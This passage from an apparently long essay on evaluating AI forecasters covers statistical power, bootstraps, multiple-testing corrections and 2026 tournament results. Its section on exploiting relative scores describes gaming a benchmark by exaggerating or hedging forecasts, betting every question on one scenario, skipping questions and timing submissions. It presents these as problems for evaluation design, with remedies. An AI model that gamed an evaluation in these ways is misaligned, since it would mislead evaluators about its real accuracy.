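| GPT-5.2 | +0.0041 ± 0.0037 | +0.0054 | −0.0044 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.0034 ± 0.0035 | +0.0006 | +0.0028 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.0015 ± 0.0017 | +0.0004 | −0.0007 |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.0077 ± 0.0038 | −0.0104 | +0.0016 |

None of the three positive edges is significant, even though these agents had information the market lacked. If the first agent's true edge is 0.0049, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,170 questions. That is far fewer than the roughly 5,800 given by the paper's formula, because the simulated agent's forecasts stayed closer than 0.15 to the market price. An evaluator who has some results should therefore use the spread of those results to plan how many more questions to include.

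The two copying agents' results match the variance formula. An average edge of −0.0077 corresponds to random errors of about 9 points, and one of −0.0015 to errors of about 4 points. The agent labelled Grok also has the smallest standard error because it stays closest to the price.

The split into sorting and calibration is less reliable than the edge itself. For the agent labelled GPT-5.2, the two parts add up to +0.0010, not +0.0041, because the decomposition treats all forecasts in a bin as identical. With 350 forecasts in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a calibration error of about 0.005 by chance, so differences of 0.002 or 0.003 mean little.

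### A live test on 104 football matches

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, ran a real test of similar design. About 24 hours before each of the tournament's 104 matches, four models searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The reference was bookmakers' odds, with the bookmaker's margin removed. These Brier scores add up the squared errors for all three results, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions:

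| Forecaster | All 104 matches | 72 group matches | 32 knockout matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers' odds | 0.4688 | 0.486 | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.489 | 0.428 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 0.491 | 0.425 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.493 | 0.429 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.485 | 0.477 |

No model beat the odds overall, but the first three models' deficits are far too small to show that they are worse than the odds. If a model's probability for the actual result typically differed from the odds by 4 percentage points, the standard error of its edge would be about 0.008, more than four times Claude's deficit. The models may also have had an advantage, because most of the odds were one bookmaker's opening odds and the models could read later news.

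Every model beat the odds in one stage of the tournament and lost to them in the other. Someone who looked only at the knockout matches could report that three of the four models had an edge. The four results are also not independent, because the models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches and all got the same eight matches wrong.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Edge is a paired measure because it compares the forecast with the price on each question before averaging. Two AI systems should also be compared question by question. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap wastes information, because much of the uncertainty in each score comes from questions that were hard for both.

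In Li and colleagues' results on about 1,500 questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (95% interval 0.173 to 0.193) and Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). The intervals overlap by more than half their width, yet the paired difference of 0.009 was significant. A difference of 0.004 between two Claude Sonnet versions was not significant.

If two systems' squared errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, scoring both systems on the same questions cuts the variance of the difference by the fraction ρ. At 0.62, the average correlation among Li and colleagues' models, this pairing reduces the variance about as much as using 2.6 times as many questions would.

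The intervals come from a paired bootstrap. The evaluator first computes the difference between the two forecasters' squared errors on each question, then randomly draws as many questions as the set contains, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. The evaluator repeats the draw thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. When the evaluator is measuring edge, one of the two forecasters is the market price.

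Language models add some noise because the same model can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Miller (2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*) recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. This helps less with forecasts than with exam questions, since the event still happens only once. Averaging the probabilities instead would test a different system, because an average forecast generally scores better than the individual forecasts.

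### Related questions

All these sample sizes assume that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next. Suppose a system forecasts seven state elections and rates the same party's chances above the market price in all of them. If that party does unexpectedly well nationwide, the system will probably gain on all seven, and if it does badly, the system will probably lose on all seven. The covariance between the edges on questions i and j is

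4(pᵢ − bᵢ)(pⱼ − bⱼ) × covariance of the two outcomes

The direction of the disagreements therefore matters too. If the system put the party's chances above the price in some states and below it in others, part of the luck would cancel out.

For groups of m questions whose edges have a correlation of ρ within each group,

effective number of questions = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 350 questions fall into 50 groups of seven, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide only as much information as 125 independent questions. In the extreme case, "Will A beat B?" and "Will B beat A?" are the same question if a draw is impossible, so asking both adds no information.

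Ignoring such groups can make results look much more certain than they are. Miller found that the correct standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

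The usual remedy is a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related questions instead of single questions. All questions about one election belong in one group, and so do forecasts of the same question on different dates. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compute their standard errors from the 50 round averages. This accounts for related questions within a round, but not for markets on the same election that appear in different rounds, and they recommend clustering for such cases. Clustering needs at least a few dozen groups to work well, so it can't fix a benchmark dominated by one election.

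Dominus drew questions individually when testing the ForecastBench entries. The superforecasters' edge was +0.0173, with a 95% interval from +0.0016 to +0.0354. All 57 of their questions came from one round, so some of the luck was probably shared, and drawing questions individually doesn't account for that. The interval would include zero if its lower half were about 10% wider.

### Testing many entries at once

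A 5% test passes one in twenty forecasters with no edge, so some entries in a benchmark with hundreds will pass by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who made this point about AI systems eventually passing the superforecasters' mark. Suppose 100 systems have no real edge, their luck is independent, and each differs from the price by about 0.1 on 250 questions. On average, the best of them will have a measured edge of about +0.016, close to what the superforecasters achieved.

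Systems that stray far from the price are also more likely to top a leaderboard. After 100 questions, a system with a true edge of +0.0025 whose forecasts differ from the price by 0.05 will usually score between −0.0025 and +0.0075. If twenty other systems each have a true edge of −0.01 and differ from the price by 0.20, the best score among them will average about +0.027, assuming their luck is independent.

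The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 527 entries, each would need a p-value below 0.000095, where the p-value is the chance of a result at least that good without any real edge. This keeps the chance of even one false winner below 5%, but it misses many real ones. False-discovery control instead aims to keep the expected share of false winners among the declared winners below 5%. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with

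0.05 × k ÷ number of tests

It finds the largest k for which the p-value is below this limit and declares the first k entries winners. Dominus applied it to the 527 entries, and these were the three best:

| Entry | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's May 2026 entry | 0.004 | 0.00009 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.017 | 0.00019 |
| Next best | 0.035 | 0.00028 |

None comes near its limit. Gu and colleagues' finding that five of 18 entries beat the market is stronger evidence of an edge.

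With Dominus's 2,000 redraws, the smallest p-value an entry could get was 0.0005, so a single outstanding entry could not have met the first limit however good it was. Meeting it would take more than 10,000 draws, and 100,000 would be safer. Winners and losers also need separate corrections. If the 442 losing entries were in the same list, they would raise the limit to about 0.042, and Cassi and the superforecasters would pass because so many others had failed.

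Other people had singled out the superforecasters and Cassi before Dominus's analysis. If only those two tests count, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.025 and both pass. This reasoning is convincing for the superforecasters, since their forecasts were collected to compare AI with them. It is weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out in July after seeing its leaderboard score. Much of the data behind that score was probably also in Dominus's test a few weeks later.

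An evaluator can avoid this problem by naming the entry first and then counting only questions that resolve afterwards. The evaluator should also fix the comparisons, the groups of related questions and the date of the final test in advance. Checking a leaderboard every night until a system takes the lead is another way of running many tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies its corrections to every pair of models, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

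The superforecasters' results allow a rough estimate of how many questions a test would need to confirm their edge. Their interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. If their true edge is the 0.0173 they scored, a test would need about 90 new resolved market questions to have 80% power. If luck doubled their score, it would need about 350.

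## Results from tournaments with human forecasters

Most of the early claims that AI forecasts as well as the best people were based on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes two such claims. Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. However, they had recalibrated the system's forecasts but not the crowd's, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed. Bridgewater's system scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, where the superforecasters' median scored 0.111. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to a few answers leaking to the AI system.

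Live tournaments avoid this problem. In 2026 they began to show AI systems performing close to the best human forecasters. The size of the gap depends on who the humans were and whether they forecast alone or as a team.

### Metaculus's bot tournaments

Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots since 2024, now under the name FutureEval. In six seasons it has also given some of the questions to its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their accuracy on the site and clear explanations.

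Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season from January to April 2026, which had 173 bots, more than 60 of them run by Metaculus, and 297 questions that counted. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus had picked at random. The shared set had 63 yes-or-no questions, 27 that asked for a number and 9 with several options. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

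Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of ten bots, chosen by their scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer. A bot therefore cannot get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. A negative head-to-head score means that the professionals were better. These are the six results, with the latest from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

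| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1 | 0.079 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6 (from the p-value) | 0.935 (two-sided) |

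The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first four seasons. Then their deficit fell from 20.03 points on 93 shared questions to 1.25 points on 99. That change is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The two teams' forecasts also became more alike. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from about 42 points to about 18.

The summer result, published on 1 December 2026, is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring, so the bots could be about six points ahead or behind. The change between the two seasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The spring test was one-sided, and a two-sided test like the summer one would give a p-value of about 0.49.

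Neither season shows that the teams are equally good. If the bots' true deficit were 1.25 points and the scores varied as much as in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions, or 13 seasons of the same size, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The spring results also varied by question. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on those with several options, but +3.47 on numeric ones. Some of the numeric advantage may come from the format, because bots submit a full probability curve through a programming interface, and some put all their weight on whole numbers, which people using the website can't easily do. Metaculus changes the question type when it discovers this. With so few questions of each type, luck could also explain the pattern.

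Individual professionals still have an advantage over individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, ranked above the tenth. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. These rankings also use summed scores, which put Preseen-Chestnut at a disadvantage because it answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions. The bot ranked 15th despite having the fifth-best average.

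The team comparison is closer than the individual one, probably because combining forecasts helps the bots more. The professionals had already seen one another's forecasts, so combining them added less. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

Adding more bots eventually makes the team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Weak bots pull the median away from the good forecasts, and many entrants probably share the same mistakes. In spring, Metaculus's own bots nearly all used the same prompt with different language models. An evaluator who used the median of all entrants as the crowd would set a much easier standard than one who used the professionals.

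No bot is clearly the best. The top ten's average scores in spring ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide. But specially built systems have overtaken plain language models. Metaculus's own bots, which search for news and then use a prompt of about 30 lines, came first in early 2025 and second the following season, but in spring 2026 the best of them, based on GPT-5.1, came 18th.

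According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professional forecasters also use language models, so FutureEval compares bots with people who may have had AI help.

### ForecastBench's parity finding

ForecastBench uses a different human standard, the median of the forecasts superforecasters made in July 2024. In early 2026 that median led the two best AI entries by 0.017 on the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. One was an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 that could search the web and run code, and its answer was the average of eight forecasts. The other came from Cassi AI. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extended the trend and predicted that AI would match the superforecaster median on dataset questions in June, on market questions in August and overall in November.

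AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that they had likely reached parity overall. The superforecasters still ranked first, but the institute could not statistically distinguish several entries from them. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each p-value is the chance that a system as accurate as the superforecasters would fall at least that far behind them.

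Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers this half of the benchmark the better test of human-like forecasting because it often requires judgement about one-off events.

These results came much earlier than most people expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. According to Good Judgment, many of the superforecasters also thought an AI win would not mean much.

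A large p-value is weak evidence of equality when the data are noisy. On ForecastBench, some noise will remain no matter how many questions the AI systems answer, because the superforecasters' score depends on a fixed set of questions from 2024. In Dominus's August data, Cassi's edge over the market price was 0.005 larger than the superforecasters' edge. That difference is smaller than the standard error of the superforecasters' edge alone (about 0.009).

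The institute warns that the extrapolation from 2024 is getting less reliable, that the overlapping intervals fit parity better than an AI lead, and that the results may shift as more questions resolve. Results have already shifted on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which scores new entries on dataset questions only. Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March, but only one still did in April. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

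The overall result has since stayed close to a tie. In October, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gave Brier Index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. The parity claim therefore applies to systems built for forecasting, not to chatbots in general.

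New human forecasts would resolve much of the uncertainty. Harford wrote in October that the institute was still gathering them. By early December, it appears not to have published results from its autumn superforecaster round.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in disputing parity, but readers can check most of its objections against the benchmark's design.

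One complaint is that the benchmark measured the superforecasters well below their best. In 2024 they had many questions and little time, worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment says about eight of them answered a typical question, while even its smallest client projects use at least 16, who can discuss the question and update their forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares one AI system with a group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than its typical member's. That complaint is weaker for the leading entries, because xAI's and Cassi's each combine several forecasts. The superforecasters' median is probably harder to beat than a typical superforecaster and easier to beat than an organised team.

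Good Judgment also objects that the two sides answered different questions, which the difficulty adjustment only partly corrects. FutureEval avoids this problem by having both sides answer the same current questions, and it lets the professionals talk to one another. In its reply to the parity claim, Good Judgment noted that the professionals had won every FutureEval season "by a large margin". Metaculus had not yet published the two 2026 seasons, in which the lead almost disappeared. But FutureEval's questions resolve within months, so its results provide no evidence about forecasts years ahead.

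Some of ForecastBench's market questions also resemble its dataset questions. Good Judgment's examples are whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can answer both largely from sports and climate records. The sources for the dataset questions are also public now, so developers can prepare for those questions, while the superforecasters saw them for the first time. Matching people on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a system would match them on a new political crisis for which little data exists.

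The last objection is that the AI systems copy the market price. Good Judgment's main evidence is a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market price, but GPT-4.5 is not one of the systems said to match the superforecasters. Copying the price would also not be enough to match them, since a forecaster that does so scores three to five points lower than they do on the Brier Index for market questions.

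Cassi's system uses the market price. It first makes its own forecast from web searches and several language models. If the result is far from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the 0.017 gap then separating it from the superforecasters. The superforecasters also had the market price, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the score isn't evidence that the system can forecast independently of the market.

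An entrant could also improve its score by copying a more accurate price from another market. ForecastBench takes its market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. If a thinly traded Manifold question also has a busy market on Polymarket, a system that repeated Polymarket's price would often be more accurate than Manifold's. Good Judgment's suspicion about the leading systems is therefore plausible, but Good Judgment has offered no direct evidence that any current leader does this.

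### The Metaculus Cups

People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the forecasting company Preseen came third. Bots were doing even better on 20 August, partway through the summer season, when they held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes was first, and Cassi's and Mantic's bots were fourth and fifth.

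These standings come from de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with Preseen, but a year earlier he argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he describes the Cups as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. One reason for caution is that luck can affect the results a lot when there are only fifty questions.

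High ranks in an open field also partly reflect participation. Metaculus has entered its own bots in three Cups:

| Season | Model | Rank in the whole field | Rank among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

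The spring bot was in the top 3% of the whole field but in the lower half of the active forecasters, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure. Its rank is the same in both columns because everyone above it had answered most of the questions. Many forecasters below it may have trailed mainly because they skipped so many questions.

In November Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing the Cup and ForecastBench. "Equal" is a fair summary of the evidence for the best specialised systems, but neither ForecastBench's overall score nor FutureEval has shown a clear AI lead. Metaculus (2026) has scheduled the next Cup to run until 1 January 2027, so its final result is still a few weeks away.

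### Interest rates and Senate races

The *Financial Times* tested an AI forecasting system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and compared it with superforecasters and the market. According to Good Judgment, the test used past decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop the system from using later information. The system did about as well as the market, and Harford also concludes that AI matches the market at forecasting these decisions.

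A system that copied the market price would get this result too. The AI's reasoning for the September 2025 decision listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices, as the sources of its starting estimate. The *Financial Times* concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

Good Judgment says that superforecasters did better that month. They gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% before it moved up. The cut happened, but if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' edge on that decision was about 0.006. The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, and the 13 between November 2024 and April 2026 are far too few to tell an edge of this size from luck.

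The superforecasters have a longer record on such decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes the newspaper's finding that they were 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025, and its *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes an earlier article saying that they also beat the market in 2023. A ratio like this can look impressive when the market is already nearly right.

From this record, Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist when the market overreacts to news. Its example is Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse, when futures prices swung sharply and superforecasters correctly held their position. The claim is too strong, because a system that reads the price can still disagree with it. The test shows only that one system did not do so profitably on a small number of decisions.

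The other comparison includes no AI, but it shows how a human edge over the market price can depend on a few related events. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored superforecasters and Polymarket on 16 races, using their forecasts from the day before the election. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, an edge of +0.015. These figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting was unfinished. With a Republican win, the edge would be +0.022.

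In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. The Democrat won, and that race contributed about 0.006 of the edge. Ohio, Michigan and Kansas together contributed another 0.006, and in all three the superforecasters again gave the winning Democrat a higher chance than the market did. Someone who simply expected Democrats to do well would also have gained on these four races.

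### The same systems under different comparisons

Cassi has faced all four kinds of opponent: superforecasters, professionals, an open field and the market price. The table compares its results with those of other leading systems, though companies update their systems and may have entered different versions in different tournaments.

| Compared with | Cassi | Other leading systems |
|---|---|---|
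| Superforecasters' median from 2024 (ForecastBench, July 2026) | Statistically indistinguishable overall (p = 0.41); ahead on market questions | xAI and Google DeepMind also indistinguishable (p = 0.14 to 0.16) |
| Individual professionals (FutureEval, spring 2026) | Behind all ten | GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas ahead of one |
| Team of ten professionals (FutureEval, summer 2026) | | Team of the top ten bots indistinguishable (−0.26) |
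| Other bots (FutureEval, spring 2026) | 6th of 173 | GreeneiBot2 1st, Preseen-Atlas 2nd, Mantic 4th |
| Open field (Metaculus Cup, 2026) | 4th on 20 August | laertes 1st and Mantic 5th on the same date; Preseen 3rd in spring |
| Market price (ForecastBench, August 2026) | Edge of +0.022, not significant after correcting for the number of entries | Most entries significantly worse than the price |

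Cassi looks strongest against the superforecasters and weakest against the professionals. Luck may explain part of this. In spring its average peer score on the shared FutureEval questions was 17.4, with an interval from 9.7 to 25.2, which includes the lowest-ranked professional's average of 18.6. The conditions also differed. The professionals could discuss their forecasts, while the superforecasters worked mostly alone. On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's system could also adjust its answer towards a crowd's price, whereas FutureEval kept the professionals' forecasts hidden.

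Matching the superforecasters also doesn't establish that a system has an edge over the crowd, because the superforecasters' own edge doesn't pass Dominus's corrected test either. Even if a system matched them exactly, an analyst who already has the market price could not be confident that the system's forecasts are more accurate than that price.

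## How entrants can exploit a relative score

Edge is a proper score, so a company that wants the highest average edge should submit its honest forecasts. But companies often enter a tournament to come first or to be able to advertise that they beat the market, and honest forecasts are not always the best way to do either.

### Prizes for rank

Suppose the price is 0.6 and a forecaster agrees with it. Reporting 0.6 gives an edge of zero whatever happens. Reporting 0.9 gives an edge of +0.15 if the event happens and −0.45 if it doesn't, an average of −0.09. But it gives the forecaster a 60% chance of finishing ahead of the price and every rival who repeated it, so 0.9 is the better report if only first place earns a prize.

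With more questions, large exaggerations stop working but small ones don't. These are the results for a forecaster who answers 50 independent questions, all correctly priced at 0.6:

| Report on every question | Expected edge | Chance of beating the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.61 | −0.0001 | 45% |
| 0.70 | −0.0100 | 24% |
| 0.90 | −0.0900 | 1% |

If any positive edge earned a prize, a forecaster with no insight would win one almost half the time. To beat many rivals as well, the forecaster needs a bigger margin and has to exaggerate more.

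A forecaster who is better than the price has the opposite incentive, because reporting closer to the price makes beating it more likely. Suppose 50 events are priced at 0.5 and each has a 60% chance of happening. An honest report of 0.6 on each beats the price if more than 55% of the events happen, which has a probability of 77%. A report of 0.51 needs only 50.5% and succeeds 90% of the time, although the expected edge falls from 0.0100 to 0.0019. Requiring a statistically significant edge does not remove this incentive, because moving towards the price reduces the noise proportionally more than it reduces the expected edge.

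*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of hedging can improve a forecaster's chance of winning however many questions a contest has. In one example, the leader knows that each event has a 90% chance, the rivals all say 50%, and the leader does better by reporting 70%. The incentive to hedge is weak, though, because with 32 questions an honest leader would lose to such rivals less than once in a thousand contests. The paper also shows that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts.

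Contestants exaggerate or hedge their forecasts to win. The winner of a 2017 college basketball contest on the data-science site Kaggle modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five.

### Lotteries and other ways to pick a winner

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proves that no contest can make honest forecasting strictly better than every alternative unless it picks the winner partly at random. Without randomness, a contest can divide the possible outcomes into wins and losses for an entrant in only finitely many ways, but the entrant can choose among infinitely many probabilities. Some dishonest forecasts must therefore do exactly as well as the honest one.

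Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance of the prize. With n entrants, and a score of 1 minus the squared error, an entrant's chance on one question is

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and a rival reports 0.9. If the higher score wins, an honest report of 0.8 wins only when the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster expects 20% of the time. Reporting 0.95 wins whenever the event happens, which raises the forecaster's chance to 80%. Under the lottery, the forecaster would estimate a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 0.8 and a 49.4% chance by reporting 0.95. Using edge instead of the score would give the same chances, because edge subtracts the price's score from both forecasters' scores, so it cancels.

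The drawback is that being more accurate barely raises a forecaster's chance of winning. If the lottery averages these chances over all questions, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants would win at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster almost always wins. This takes a very large number of questions because, among 100 entrants, a forecaster whose edge is 0.02 better than the others' average wins each lottery 1.02% of the time instead of 1%.

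*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proposes a random method that needs far fewer questions but ensures only approximately honest forecasts. In *WOMAC* (2025), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, which they attribute to the randomness. Their own method, which is not random, scores each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' answers, weighted to fit the outcomes, instead of the outcomes themselves. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% might be compared with an estimate of 4% instead of 100%. On real forecasting data, this predicted later performance better than ordinary scoring did. But it is a poor way to find an edge over the crowd, because a system that correctly disagrees with all its rivals would score badly.

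The simplest remedy for most AI evaluations is to avoid a single prize. If the organiser pays each entrant in proportion to its edge, plus a fixed amount so that payments stay positive, honest forecasts earn the most on average. An organiser who needs a winner can use the tournament to choose a few finalists, then test them on new questions.

### Many bets on one scenario

Exaggeration works better when questions are related. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend scoring edge to stop systems from copying human forecasts, but they describe a strategy that can win under edge scoring. Suppose that in September 2024 a system has to forecast US policy in 2025, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. An honest system estimates the chance of each policy under each presidential candidate and averages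 the two. A system designed to come first can instead assume that one candidate will win and answer every question accordingly.

Their mathematical example uses a hidden coin toss, which decides whether all later flips come up heads with a chance of 2/3 or 1/3. Nobody sees the hidden toss, so the honest forecast for every flip is 1/2. Paleka and colleagues use log scores. Against a price of 0.5, the expected edges are:

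| Forecast on every flip | If the hidden toss favours heads | If it favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | +0.028 | −0.083 | −0.028 |
| 1/3 | −0.083 | +0.028 | −0.028 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but never comes first. Adding questions makes the problem worse. If the evaluator treated 1,000 flips as independent, a gambler who guessed the hidden toss correctly would have an edge more than five standard errors above zero.

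It is unclear whether current AI systems do this deliberately, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that language models are consistent enough across questions to do so. A benchmark with hundreds of entries can still reward the strategy by accident, because some systems will happen to lean toward the actual outcome of an election or a war.

A designer can repeat the evaluation over several periods, since a gambler would have only a 1 in 32 chance of guessing five separate coin tosses correctly. Paleka and colleagues point out that the forecast dates have to change as well as the resolution dates, so that the same election is not still undecided in every period. Asking about the scenario itself also helps, because a system contradicts itself if it gives a candidate a 50% chance but forecasts next year's policies as if that candidate had already won.

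Limiting each developer to one entry also matters. Kaggle's basketball contest allowed two models per participant. In the coin example, a developer with two entries could submit 2/3 on every flip in one entry and 1/3 in the other, and one of the two would almost certainly beat the price.

### Skipping questions and waiting for news

Suppose an evaluation has 200 questions, and ten of the prices are out of date: each is 0.40, although news has raised the event's chance to 0.95. A system that has read the news gains an expected edge of about 0.30 on each of the ten. If it answers only those ten, its average edge is about 0.30. If it also answers the other 190 by copying the price, its average falls to about 0.015, even though its forecasts contain the same information.

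The remedy is to give every entrant the same questions and enter the reference price for any they skip. A skipped question then adds zero edge but still counts in the average, so both versions of the system score 0.015. This penalizes skipping less than ForecastBench's rule of entering 0.5, and it suits systems that can identify questions they are unlikely to forecast well. *TimeSeek* (2026) suggests training agents to choose between making a forecast, searching for more evidence and deferring to another source. For an analyst who already has the price, deferring to it is a sensible answer, and the system should not be penalized for it.

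In this example, even an edge of 0.015 comes from reading the news before the price moved. If entrants can submit at any time during a week and the evaluator compares every forecast with Monday's price, their best strategy is to wait until Sunday. Comparing each forecast with the price at the moment of submission is better, but a program can still monitor the news all week and submit in the few minutes before traders react. If the evaluator sets one deadline for everyone and uses the price at that deadline, entrants can't choose their moment.

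Entrants should also not see one another's forecasts before the deadline. Foresight Arena, the benchmark from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, prevents this by having entrants submit encoded forecasts and reveal them later. Such a system needs to penalize unrevealed forecasts, or entrants could withhold the ones that later news has made look bad. Foresight Arena's public record prevents a developer from deleting an agent's bad rounds, but any Ethereum address can register, so a developer could run ten agents and advertise only the best one.

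Live standings also encourage entrants who are behind near the end to gamble, because they have little to lose. Witkowski and colleagues' basic contest avoids this by collecting every forecast before the first event resolves. In a tournament that lasts months, the organiser can at least hide the standings until the last deadline.

An entrant might also move the reference price. If the price is 0.30 and the entrant agrees with it, pushing the recorded price to 0.40 gives an honest forecast of 0.30 an expected edge of 0.01. This can cost very little in a thin market, like the Kalshi inflation contract described earlier. Requiring a minimum trading volume and averaging the price over several hours both make it more expensive, especially if the evaluator picks those hours at random.

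### Training models on relative rewards

Developers can also train a model directly on the score that an evaluation uses. With edge, this turns out to be the same as training on the Brier score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, use a common method in which the model answers each question eight times. Training then makes answers more likely if they scored above the average of the eight:

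training signal = answer's score − average score of the group

Subtracting the price's score from the scores of all eight answers lowers their average by the same amount, so each answer's score relative to the average stays the same. This may be why no published model appears to have been trained on edge itself. Despite its name, *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the Brier score as the reward in its main experiments.

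Turtel and colleagues trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about past news events and tested it on 965 others. They tried five strictly proper scores as rewards, including these three:

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| A score that mainly counts errors near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 |

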